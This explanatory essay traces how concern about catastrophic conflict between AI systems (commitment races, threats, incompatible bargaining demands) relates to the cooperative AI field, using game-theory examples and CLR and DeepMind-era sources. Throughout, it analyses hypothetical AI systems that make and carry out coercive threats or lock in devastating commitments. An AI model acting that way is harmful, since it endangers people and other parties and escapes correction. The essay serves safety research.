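# Did Cooperative AI Dilute the Concern About Catastrophic Conflict Between AI Systems?

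## What it would mean for the safety motivation to be diluted

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how artificial intelligence can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name, and in 2021 a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), started with a $15 million commitment to support it. Around 2019, a much smaller group of researchers was warning more specifically that advanced AI systems might commit to incompatible demands, or to threats they would then carry out, and that this could lead to catastrophe even if every system did what its owner wanted.

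Cooperative AI overlaps with the study of catastrophic conflict between AI systems, and people disagree about how the larger subject affected the smaller one. Some think the new field took up the concern about catastrophe and brought it money, researchers and better tools. Others think an easier and more agreeable subject replaced it. "Dilution" is a loose word for the second view, and whether it happened depends a good deal on what the word means. Defining it precisely takes a little game theory.

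### The games behind the dispute

A game, in the theorist's sense, consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, the four possible outcomes are:

| Outcome in Chicken | First driver gets | Second driver gets |
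|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first driver swerves | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the second driver swerves | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither swerves, and they crash | 0 | 0 |

There are two stable outcomes, one for each driver going straight while the other swerves. Neither driver gains by changing course alone, but each prefers the outcome in which the other swerves. If they can't agree on who swerves, the remaining equilibrium is for each to swerve at random half the time. They then crash in one round out of four and average 0.75 each, less than the 1 each would get if both swerved.

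A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel escapes this. The other driver's best reply is now to swerve, so the first gets 1.5. Throwing away the wheel is a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe will be carried out. But if both drivers do it at the same moment, both get 0. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worried that AI systems would face the same pressure to bind themselves early, before they knew what the others had done.

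The Prisoner's Dilemma looks similar on paper and works quite differently. One player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | -0.5, 1.5 |
| Defect | 1.5, -0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (1.5 against 1, or 0 against -0.5), so two self-interested players end with 0 each when they could have had 1. Talking does not help, but a conditional commitment does. If one player can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other cooperates, the other faces a choice between 1 and 0 and cooperates too. In Chicken, however, the ability to commit can also lead to disaster for both players, so a researcher who makes commitments easier for machines may solve one problem while making the other worse.

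Both are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Chess is pure conflict, since whatever one side gains the other loses. Mixed motives are the normal case. If games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, there are 144 two-player games with two choices each, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

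A social dilemma is a type of mixed-motive game in which each player always gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. Chicken does not qualify under this definition, because a driver who expects the other to go straight does better by swerving. Some researchers call Chicken a social dilemma anyway, so the phrase in a paper's title is weak evidence of what the paper is about.

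Then there is the bargaining problem: several agreements all beat disagreement, but they favour different parties. Suppose two friends would rather hear a concert together than apart, and one prefers Bach while the other prefers Stravinsky (the payoffs here are invented):

| Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different ones. Once they agree on a concert, neither is tempted to break the agreement. But goodwill alone is not enough for them to choose one, and if each firmly holds out for their favourite, they spend the evening apart. Two AI systems that each insist on 60% of a contested resource are in the same position, with higher stakes.

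Commitments can also fail because the other side misreads them. Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), built an example that Rohin Shah retold in the Alignment Newsletter (May 2021), a digest of AI safety research. A Proposer offers a split of $10, and a Responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Over many rounds, the Responder rejects every split that gives it less than $4. It may be building a reputation to earn better offers later, or it may have committed itself to refusing. The Proposer can't tell which from those rounds, however many it observes. If it assumes the Responder is building a reputation, it will keep $9 in a single final round, when reputation no longer matters, and get nothing if the Responder was in fact committed to refusing.

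Much of the later research uses multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. Two programs might play the Prisoner's Dilemma thousands of times, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own score. Clifton's overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *CLR's recent work on multi-agent systems* (2021), describes a small experiment with a learning algorithm called LOLA, in which each agent takes account of how the other is learning. Clifton and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs to imitate systems from different developers. The pairs cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in repeated Bach or Stravinsky they often reached outcomes that were worse for both than an agreement available to them. Clifton called this unsurprising, and the game is tiny, but the result shows that an algorithm can do well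 on social dilemmas and still be bad at bargaining. A good part of the argument about dilution depends on that difference.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. For example, an AI system might threaten to create such suffering unless a rival gives way, and then carry out the threat because the rival had bound itself never to give way. CLR is a charity that exists to reduce s-risks, which is a large part of why it studies conflict. But people who don't share its ethics can also have reason to care, because Clifton's overview adds that conflict between AI systems could also threaten humanity's existence, or waste so much that civilization falls far short of what it might have been.

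### Four tests for dilution

The simplest test is whether agendas, grant calls and papers give catastrophic conflict as a reason for the work. This test is easy to misapply, because work can still be meant to prevent catastrophic conflict even if the document describing it never mentions s-risks. Clifton's 2021 remark that considerations other than s-risks motivated the cooperative AI agenda was meant to show that people with other priorities also had reason to want cooperative machines. People also fit their stated reasons to their readers, so someone who submits a paper to a machine learning workshop may well leave out their main motive.

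It helps to judge a paper by the problem it studies rather than by its introduction. If it deals with incompatible commitments or threats, it bears directly on the original concern. This standard may be slightly too strict, since Clifton lists five possible causes of conflict between intelligent agents: uncertainty about each other's resolve or strength, inability to commit to a negotiated deal, misreading an innocent act as a hostile one, incompatible commitments, and a lack of interest in agreement or a wish to do harm. Research on any of these deserves some credit, and more than research on how agents learn to share a common pasture, where everyone can see what cooperation would look like.

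Resources, meaning money and people, are hard to measure. *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (Cook, 2025) reports that CLR hoped to raise $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. CAIF's $15 million is almost 40 times as much, but the ratio means very little because the $15 million is a founding commitment and the $400,000 is the gap in one year's budget. Headcounts are also hard to compare, because some people belong to both groups. Clifton, for example, is the third of many authors on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report that CAIF published.

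The last test is whether anyone could use the results against the original failure. It also matters what else the results could be used for. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit in the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, explains the idea of differential progress with cars and seat belts. The number of people who die on the road depends partly on whether fast cars or seat belts arrive first. Similarly, a method that helps machines keep promises is worth more if it does not equally help them make threats. Dafoe and colleagues accept that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones.

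The tests can give different verdicts on the same work. Suppose an engineer who has never thought about catastrophe finds an easy way for delivery drones to prove to one another what they have committed to. That work fails on stated motive but might do very well on results. A grant proposal that opens with war between AI systems and then proposes training agents to pick apples without stripping the orchard passes on motive but might do poorly on results. Results matter most to anyone who wants to prevent the catastrophe, but they are also the hardest to judge, because the catastrophe has not happened and nobody can watch a method avert it. In practice, the problem a piece of work studies is probably the best guide to whether its results could ever help.

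### Share and amount

Suppose five researchers work on cooperation between AI systems, and all five study catastrophic conflict. A broad field forms around them, and some years later it has 100 researchers, ten of whom study catastrophic conflict. The share of researchers studying it has fallen from 100% to 10%, but the number has doubled.

Whether that is dilution depends on what one fears. If the aim is to solve certain problems, a drop from five people working on them to three would clearly be dilution, but a rise to ten is an improvement, and the other 90 do no harm by studying something else. A falling share can still do harm indirectly. Newcomers learn what the field is about from its typical papers, reviewers reward what they recognise, and a donor who has paid for "cooperative AI" may believe that catastrophic conflict is already being addressed. So a low share today could limit how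 much work is done on these problems later, a prediction one can check by measuring that work.

### Rival readings of what happened

Perhaps the most pessimistic reading is that work on social dilemmas displaced work on threats and incompatible commitments. On this account, social dilemmas were easier to turn into experiments and less strange to explain to colleagues, so they attracted money and talented people, including some that would otherwise have gone to the other problems. The nearest thing to published support is Clifton's complaint that the social dilemmas popular in MARL had a single obvious cooperative outcome and so missed some of the main obstacles to real cooperation. That shows a mismatch between the benchmarks and the concern, but not that anyone stopped working on the concern to work on the benchmarks.

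Someone who favours faithful translation would reply that the concern is still there in academic terms, with "commitment problems" and "bargaining" replacing the earlier writers' wars between superhuman machines. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* sets out to address bargaining failures and cites two accounts of them, the Center's own 2019 agenda and the founding paper of cooperative AI. This suggests that at least one writer in the narrow group recognised the problem in both. But a writer can recognise a problem in a long paper and still think it gets too few pages.

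There is also a practical argument for translation, which Clifton raises as a doubt about CLR's own approach. Working on cooperation in general might be the best way to prevent catastrophic conflicts, even though preventing only those conflicts looks like a smaller and easier job. Much of the disagreement between the two readings depends on whether this is true. If it is, a good deal of work that never mentions catastrophe helps to prevent it, but otherwise most of the field's output is irrelevant to that goal, however good it is in its own terms.

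A third possibility is that the broad field grew for its own reasons while research on conflict continued alongside it, neither losing resources to it nor gaining much from it. In December 2025, Cook still described CLR's research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems, which fits this reading. But this shows only that the research survived, not that it grew, and it could have survived even if it had been displaced.

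Finally, the concern and the field may have been separate from the start, in which case "dilution" is the wrong word, because the concern never belonged to the field. The dates give this some support. Dafoe and colleagues date their first draft to August 2019, some months before CLR published its agenda, and they present the field largely as an outgrowth of existing research on multi-agent systems. Complete separation is harder to believe, because the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists among the charity's achievements that it contributed to the scale-up of cooperative AI by advising a funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. A charity reviewing its own year has some reason to overstate its influence, but it would be odd to invent the connection. It seems more likely that the two began separately and then had a good deal of contact, which is compatible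 with any of the other three readings of what came afterwards.

### Diluted compared with what?

Whether the concern was diluted also depends on the baseline. Comparing the present with 2019 is probably misleading, because interest in AI safety of every kind grew over those years. The better comparison is with a world in which nobody founded the broad field. In the example above, the number of conflict researchers doubled from five to ten. If there would have been 20 without cooperative AI, the field left half as many people working on conflict as there would otherwise have been, despite that growth. If there would have been six, the field added four.

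Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the evidence has to be indirect. It includes whether CAIF's donors would otherwise have funded research on threats or something unrelated to AI conflict. It also includes where the researchers came from, and whether those who arrived for the social dilemmas later moved on to bargaining and commitment. Clifton wrote in 2021 that AI safety was short of people with expertise in multi-agent systems, and that cooperation failures between systems acting for different owners were getting more attention, partly through the new agendas. That shortage makes it more likely that a larger field would help, provided that some of the people it trained went on to the harder problem.

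## 2019: commitment races and catastrophic conflict between AI systems

In August 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo posted *The Commitment Races problem* on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. The post is short and informal, and Kokotajlo warned that its claims were strong, vague and weakly held. Others had worried about versions of the problem since at least 2009. Kokotajlo generalized it and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, which might also be able to rewrite its own code.

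### Why agents would race to commit

The argument concerns what Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Moral philosophers use the term more broadly. Such an agent ignores how it came to face its options. If a rival has deliberately made refusal harmful to it, the agent compares the harm from refusing with the harm from complying and picks the smaller. Someone who refuses on principle to pay a blackmailer, knowing that paying would do them less harm, is not a consequentialist in this sense.

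Kokotajlo calls consequentialists "bullies" and "cowards" because they both make threats and give in to them. A consequentialist will threaten a victim whenever it expects the victim to comply without retaliating. It will also comply with a threat it believes, because by then complying is less harmful than resisting. Reputation normally keeps both tendencies in check. For example, a child who hands over lunch money today invites more bullying tomorrow, so resisting may be better. But this only works if future encounters matter more than the present one, and when the stakes are high enough, a single threat can outweigh any concern for reputation.

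If two such agents meet, each will adapt to whatever the other has already committed to, so each wants to commit first. In Chicken, an agent can do this by throwing out its steering wheel, which leaves the other to swerve or crash. When two agents are dividing a pie, the first to commit to a large share leaves the other to choose between a small share and a fight. A potential victim can also protect itself by committing, before anyone threatens it, never to give in. Repeated play doesn't reliably remove the advantage of committing first. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, shows that many outcomes can be stable if the players punish departures from them, so a player that commits early to such punishments may be able to steer the game towards the outcome it prefers.

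"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, for which clock time is only a helpful metaphor. For example, system A might bind itself at noon and system B at one o'clock. If B heard about A's commitment at half past twelve, A was first and B gives way. If B doesn't hear until two, it was as ignorant as A when it committed, and the hour between them made no difference. B could also learn of A's commitment without any news, by working out in advance what A will do.

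An agent ordinarily does better to learn more before it commits, but a consequentialist that learns of a rival's commitment will submit to it, so it has a reason to commit before it learns of one. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot or pass it on. Both gain if the passing continues, but each would like to take the pot just before the other does. Likewise, the agents as a group would benefit from more thought before anyone commits, but each gains by cutting its own thinking short.

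Kokotajlo thought the pressure to commit early would be worst among agents that never meet. An "updateless" agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned certain facts, so it in effect makes many commitments at once. If distant agents can predict one another in enough detail, they might bargain without any contact, which is known as acausal trade. They couldn't bluff, because the others could in effect read their thoughts. This is probably the part of the post that sceptical readers will find least convincing, but the basic argument requires only two ordinary systems that can bind themselves and are slow to learn about each other.

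### Why machines might do worse than people

In the post, Kokotajlo addressed the objection that people seldom threaten each other with ruin and that costly fights are fairly rare. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system could make a devastating lifelong commitment just by altering its code, which no human can do on a whim, and that others would find its commitments easier to believe. Some AI aggressors might also be harder to retaliate against than human ones. Reputation might restrain them less, partly because a single threat could do so much damage, and partly because they might not expect to live among other powerful agents that prey on the weak. Finally, people do carry out brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially under anarchy, and Kokotajlo wanted AI to be less prone to this than people are.

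He illustrates the danger of commitment with a friend who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she couldn't have gone through with it, but a toddler able to bind herself to any commitment would have been in real danger.

In 2019, it was unclear how much easier AI would make credible commitments. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), CLR's research agenda, listed reasons to doubt that it would make them easier. Machines lack the signals that evolution gave people, such as visible anger, and a promise from a system nobody can interpret may not convince anyone. If AI systems are as opaque to each other as people are, Kokotajlo's case is considerably weaker, though the incentive to commit early remains.

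### Two illustrations

The numbers in both of these examples are illustrations and come from no study. In the first, two AI systems are dividing 100 units of a resource, and each can either yield or lock in a demand for 60. Each cell gives A's share first:

| Illustration (a) | B yields | B locks in |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A locks in | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Locking in gains A 10 units if B yields but loses it 40 if B also locks in, so A does better by locking in only if B is unlikely to do so. If B locks in with probability p, A expects 60(1 − p) units from locking in and 50(1 − p) + 40p from yielding. The two are equal at p = 0.2. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium each system locks in with probability 0.2, and they end up in conflict 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Each system expects 48 units, compared with 50 if both yielded.

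The 4% figure depends on how much the systems can demand and how bad a fight would be. If they demand 80 units instead of 60, leaving 20 for a side that yields, the equilibrium probability of locking in rises to 0.6 and conflict occurs 36% of the time. But conflict is rarer when it would do more damage. If a fight costs each side 100 units instead of leaving it with nothing, the original demand for 60 leads to conflict less than once in 200 encounters. This deterrent effect is a reason for optimism, although one case in 200 would still be alarming if the fight were between the most powerful systems on Earth.

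The equilibrium also assumes that each system knows how likely the other is to lock in. Suppose each estimates that chance at only 10%. Locking in then looks worth 54 units and yielding 49, so both lock in and conflict is certain. Each reasoned correctly given what it believed. If B had seen A's commitment before choosing, it would have yielded and taken the 40 units, avoiding the conflict.

The second illustration, based on a case in Kokotajlo's post, involves no greed. Two AGIs each decide, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

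The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both standard rules for choosing a fair agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. One argument for the Nash solution is that removing an option nobody would have chosen never changes the outcome. One argument for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is that neither side ever ends up worse off when there is more to share.

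Let the two agents' payoffs be u1 and u2, with 0 each if they fail to agree, and let the best available agreements lie on the curve u2 = 1 − u1². The Nash solution maximises u1(1 − u1²), which has its maximum at 1 − 3u1² = 0, so u1 is about 0.577 and u2 about 0.667. Each agent can get at most 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets u1 equal to u2, and solving u = 1 − u² gives about 0.618 for each.

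| Illustration (b) | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The first agent does better under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second does better under Nash. If each insists on the rule that favours it, the first demands 0.618. This leaves at most 0.618 for the second, which demands 0.667, about 0.05 more than is available. If both agents have committed to fight rather than accept less, they lose everything over that small difference.

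### Would capable agents avoid the trap?

Kokotajlo argues that even very capable agents could make commitments that a human reader can see would end badly, because an agent's capability when it commits matters more than the capability it eventually reaches. The agent has to weigh the benefits of further thought against the advantage of influencing others who may already be learning about it. That advantage pushes it to commit earlier than would otherwise be best, possibly before it is as wise as people are in the relevant respects. It could still have to honour that commitment when a war begins, even if it has become far more capable by then.

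Kokotajlo also considered a cleverer version of the objection, which was that an AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would presumably fall for many other silly arguments about acting before it's too late, and would be too foolish to hurt anyone. He hoped this was true but didn't want to count on it.

The dispute continued in 2023, when DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* addressed several arguments for expecting capable AI to avoid conflict. One is that conflict is wasteful, so intelligent agents will find a deal that both prefer. DiGiovanni answers that a choice can turn out badly even if it was the best option given what an agent knew at the time. In illustration (a), for example, two systems each put the other's chance of locking in at 10%. They regret the outcome, but neither had a reason to act differently beforehand.

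Another argument is that capable agents will have solved cooperation, because they can make conditional commitments like those that resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma. DiGiovanni grants that this may work where everyone agrees on which outcome to aim for. In a bargaining problem, the agents disagree about that, and greater intelligence won't necessarily lead them to agree. It might just make each agent better at pressing for the outcome it prefers.

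Perhaps the best optimistic proposal is that an agent should commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones, so that nobody gains by demanding too much. But this prevents conflict only if the other side moderates its demands in response. The other side may have already committed, or may be deliberately ignoring its rivals' actions so that they can't influence it, as the fair agent is also doing. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect AGIs to converge on procedures similar enough to make their demands compatible.

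Smarter conditional commitments would still help in some cases. If the agents in illustration (b) had never considered each other's rule, a commitment that allowed for unforeseen but reasonable notions of fairness could prevent conflict between them. It would help much less if both agents knew both rules and each preferred its own. DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and objects mainly to overconfidence that they will. I also think these replies show that capable agents could fall into the trap, but provide little evidence of how often they would.

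In April 2025, a post titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that agents don't need to rush to commit. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it learns, for instance by simulating its rival, what the rival has committed to. Both sides would then choose their demands without seeing the other's, each knowing that the other was doing the same, and each would have a reason to ask for about half.

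To keep a small misjudgement from turning into a disaster, the author suggested graded punishment. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's punishment increases the other's, but the shares converge to x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), which gives each side 47%. Together they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it. The extra punishment is meant to deter gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope that the other side would give in, and lose nothing if it didn't.

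The rule works less well when the demands overlap by more. Two demands for 60% leave each side with 20%, which beats the 0 in illustration (a) but also makes locking in more tempting. The equilibrium probability of locking in rises from 0.2 to about 0.33, and each side's expected payoff falls from 48 units to about 46.7, so the rule leaves both systems slightly worse off in this small game. The author argued that superintelligent agents would avoid large overlaps by guessing each other's demands well, but this assumes away much of the problem.

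The author had other doubts about the solution. Within days, the author added a note at the top of the post giving it a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately and so expose itself to the rival's threats. Three days later, the author added another note describing a possibly fatal flaw. The solution requires agents to refuse the demands of any agent that has made itself unable to negotiate, like a rock with an ultimatum attached. But a sensible agent could make an exception and yield to any agent that did this before it could have known about the exception. Yielding in those cases improves the sensible agent's results and can't encourage anyone to make such a commitment. If everyone reasons this way, though, agents benefit from committing early, before they learn about the exception, and the race resumes.

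A commenter replied that refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, and so makes that decision less common. The post's author thought this might be a better explanation than the post's of why races would end fairly, but had become less sure that they would end fairly. The author still thought graded punishment could keep a small overlap from escalating.

### From a post to a research agenda

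CLR had meanwhile made conflict between AI systems the subject of a research programme. Its agenda came out as a series of posts in December 2019, under the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation, and CLR's website dates the complete document January 2020. *EAF Research agenda* stated its purpose as finding technical and governance measures to avoid conflict between transformative AI systems, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In the agenda, Clifton described commitment races as a worrying dynamic, cited Kokotajlo's post, and named Kokotajlo as one of the people whose writings led to parts of the agenda.

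In a preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it was motivated by s-risks arising from conflict, which it considered among the most important, tractable and neglected. It was particularly worried about strategic threats against altruistic values, which it thought might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. If an agent cares about the welfare of others, a blackmailer can try to coerce it by threatening to harm them. The Center cited the Cold War as evidence of how dangerous strategic threats had already been.

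The agenda has six areas:

| Area | An example of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | Whether conflict is less likely with one dominant AI system than with several |
| Credibility | What would make others believe an AI system's promises and threats |
| Peaceful bargaining | Which ways of settling a dispute rational agents would prefer to fighting |
| Contemporary AI architectures | How to get deep reinforcement learners to cooperate in social dilemmas |
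| Humans in the loop | How people behave when they bargain with machines or through them |
| Foundations of rational agency | How agents with limited computing power should reason, and whether agents can cooperate without contact |

Much of the thinking comes from the study of war. Clifton uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries want a territory they can't divide. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, the first country would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. On average, war would then be worth 50 to the first country and 10 to the second. If they instead let a simulator they both trusted decide the outcome, they would avoid the losses from fighting and could expect 70 and 30. So an indivisible prize is not enough to explain why rational parties fight. Clifton concludes that the more likely explanations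 are that they can't trust each other to honour a settlement, or that each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

AI could make both threats and promises more credible. In a simple model, carrying out a threat after the victim has refused to give in only leaves the threatener worse off, so a victim who understands this can safely refuse. Refusing is no longer safe if the threatener has removed its own option of backing down. Software might also be able to make promises that people can't. The agenda describes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, due to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, that reads the other player's source code and cooperates only if it is identical to its own. When both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program.

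Transparency can also encourage some dangerous commitments. A country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device before the device is ready. But being watched also makes some commitments worthwhile, which Clifton explains by returning to the steering wheel example: there's little point in throwing out the wheel unless the other driver can see it. The agenda includes a short section on the possible harms of the research itself. The first harm listed is that a better understanding of credible commitment could make threats more common and more effective.

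To address commitment races, Clifton suggests that an agent that would have said "hand over the prize or I attack" should instead commit to attacking only if the other side refuses a particular split. If both agents use the same bargaining solution to pick the split, both prefer this to an ordinary game of Chicken, and nobody carries out a threat. Clifton calls the mechanism brittle because it fails if the agents use different solutions, as in illustration (b), or if their estimates of the payoffs differ slightly. Taking turns making offers might be sturdier. Clifton also discusses surrogate goals in the same part of the agenda, which would divert threats towards something the victim doesn't really value.

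### How broad the agenda already was

Unlike Kokotajlo's post, the CLR agenda has a section on machine learning, part of which covers deep reinforcement learners (agents built on neural networks) in social dilemmas. Clifton thought experiments with such agents might be directly relevant if some of the methods then in use survived in transformative AI, and could lay useful groundwork even if none did.

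Clifton, like some other researchers, counts Chicken as a social dilemma. Let R be each player's payoff when both cooperate and P each player's payoff when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Clifton's definition requires that R is greater than both P and S, that 2R is greater than T + S, and that the game has at least one of "greed" (T is greater than R) and "fear" (P is greater than S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. Chicken has only greed, and the payoffs given for it make 2R equal to T + S, so it narrowly fails the second condition. Including Chicken allows Clifton to write that many of the cooperation failures of interest amount to mutual defection in a social dilemma.

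Bargaining remained part of the agenda when it turned to machine learning. Clifton sketches a scheme where two learning agents, or the people overseeing them, first agree on a welfare function, a formula that combines both agents' results into one score. They adopt the pair of strategies that maximises the score, watch for defection, and punish it. But they still have to choose the formula. On the curve in illustration (b), maximising the sum of the payoffs gives the first agent 0.5 and the second 0.75, so the first agent would like that rule even less than Nash. According to Clifton, several existing methods for getting learning agents to cooperate had implicitly used the sum, which means the programmer settles the bargaining problem.

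In theory, an agent can enforce cooperation with grim trigger, which means doing its worst to the other agent forever after a single defection. Kokotajlo had given this strategy as an example of the devastating commitments that AI would make possible. Clifton called it extremely dangerous and proposed training agents to use more forgiving punishments. So even in the part of the agenda closest to ordinary machine learning, the experiments were meant to address threats and incompatible demands as well as the failure to cooperate.

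The Center on Long-Term Risk also wrote for a broad readership. Its main audience was people in AI safety and strategy, and its secondary audience was academics in relevant subfields, some of whom it hoped would take up the questions themselves. The agenda lists the disciplines each area draws on, such as machine learning, international relations or behavioural economics. The introduction covers catastrophic failures of cooperation but doesn't mention s-risks, although the preface published alongside it opens with them. The introduction would already count as a partial dilution of the preface if judged only by the reasons it gives for the work.

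A reader of the preface asked whether a focus on s-risks leads to meaningfully different technical goals. Clifton, speaking personally, answered that it definitely changes which AI safety problems come first, and that it also draws attention to particular dangers, such as an attempt to give AI human values that narrowly fails and produces something very bad. For the agenda, though, Clifton had tried to pick directions that were especially important for s-risks and also valuable to people who don't focus on them. Rohin Shah saw less overlap and thought that people with other priorities would usually do better to work on other kinds of safety research.

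Clifton's answer means that the broadening began within the group most worried about catastrophic conflict, before anyone had announced a field called cooperative AI. The broadening was at least partly deliberate, but each direction still had to matter for s-risks. Someone who chose problems only for their general usefulness could start from the same agenda, keep the social dilemmas, and leave out most of the material on threats.

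## 2020: how "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" restated the problem

The first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* dates from August 2019, the same month Kokotajlo posted about commitment races. Seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the lead author, Allan Dafoe, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They prepared the paper for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

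*Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), the workshop's announcement, invited papers on ten topics. Two, "resolving commitment problems" and "negotiation and bargaining agents", are close to the 2019 concern. The invited speakers included James Fearon, a political scientist who studies why rational states go to war. Judging by their titles, the four short talks by other researchers had milder subjects: coordinating a team, learning by watching others, and, in two of the talks, working out what a person wants and helping with it.

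### How much came from the 2019 concern

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" cites several hundred works, but not Kokotajlo's post or Clifton's agenda, although the agenda had been public for almost a year. It does cite one agenda from AI safety, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, and notes in a footnote that this agenda partly concerns cooperation. Its review of earlier work starts with simulations from the 1970s and 1980s and goes on to automated auctions, negotiation programs and multi-agent learning.

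Some of the resemblance between the two lines of work comes from shared sources. Dafoe's group and Clifton both use Robert Powell's research on war and Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of programs that read each other's code. Two groups that start from the same political science and game theory will arrive at similar lists of problems without borrowing from each other.

The people involved in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" were closer to the concern about catastrophe than its references suggest. Dafoe, one of its authors, gave a talk in Boston in 2017 on the premise that AI could destabilise international politics and might pose existential risks. The acknowledgements thank Critch, along with Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, two philosophers known for their work on existential risk, so several people who commented on the paper had catastrophe in mind too. Even so, the paper seems more like a separate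 project than a translation of that concern.

### Four capabilities and two examples

Dafoe and colleagues devote most of the paper to four things that cooperation may require. They illustrate all four with self-driving cars, a problem for the near future, and with pandemic preparedness, chosen to show how much is at stake in cooperation worldwide:

| Capability | Self-driving cars | Pandemic preparedness |
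|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Guessing that a pedestrian looking at a phone hasn't seen the car | Judging what each country can afford and how much it stands to lose |
| Communication | Warning the cars behind about debris on the road | Reporting an outbreak honestly |
| Commitment | Promising to keep moving if another car makes room | Keeping an agreement to share supplies once a crisis begins |
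| Institutions | Setting a congestion charge | Building international bodies that countries accept as legitimate |

The paper uses small games to show why one capability can't replace another. In one, two researchers each choose a problem to work on. The first prefers problem C whatever happens, while the second is happy with C or D as long as they work together. With the paper's payoffs, the second should choose C only if they think the first is at least 52% likely to do so. If the second doesn't know what the first prefers, they may choose D, and both lose. Understanding the first researcher's preferences is enough to prevent this.

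In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. Even if both know this, they may still hunt hares, because hunting the stag is only worthwhile for a hunter who is at least 55% sure the other will join. Talking helps here, because a hunter who says he will hunt the stag, and is believed, does best by actually hunting it.

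Talk helps much less in Chicken because each driver wants to announce that they are going straight, and the other can pretend not to hear. Commitment can help here. Finally, institutions can change the game itself, for example by making the players meet again or by punishing whoever defects. Fearon suggested that this is the harder and more important kind of problem.

Neither of the paper's two main examples has a powerful AI system threatening another. Self-driving cars act for different owners, as in the 2019 concern, but a failure mostly means lost time or a lost parking space. A failure in pandemic preparedness can kill millions of people, but the parties are governments. Dafoe and colleagues list disarmament and avoiding nuclear war among the global problems of cooperation, but say such problems won't be the field's immediate focus.

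### What the field left out

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" defines the field's scope precisely, to keep "cooperative AI" from becoming a vague label that also covers aligned, trustworthy and beneficial AI. It takes agents' basic preferences as given, so alignment, which means getting a machine to want what its owner intends, falls largely outside the field. The paper calls alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine that serves them, while cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems between several parties whose wishes all count.

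This division fits the 2019 concern well. Kokotajlo also thought alignment could succeed and leave the worst problem unsolved. In *The Commitment Races problem* he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if solving bargaining mattered even more than aligning AI with human values. He thought an aligned system that fought systems with other values might make its creators wish they had built one that only wanted paperclips. Dafoe and colleagues argue, more calmly, that alignment research gives too little attention to bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment.

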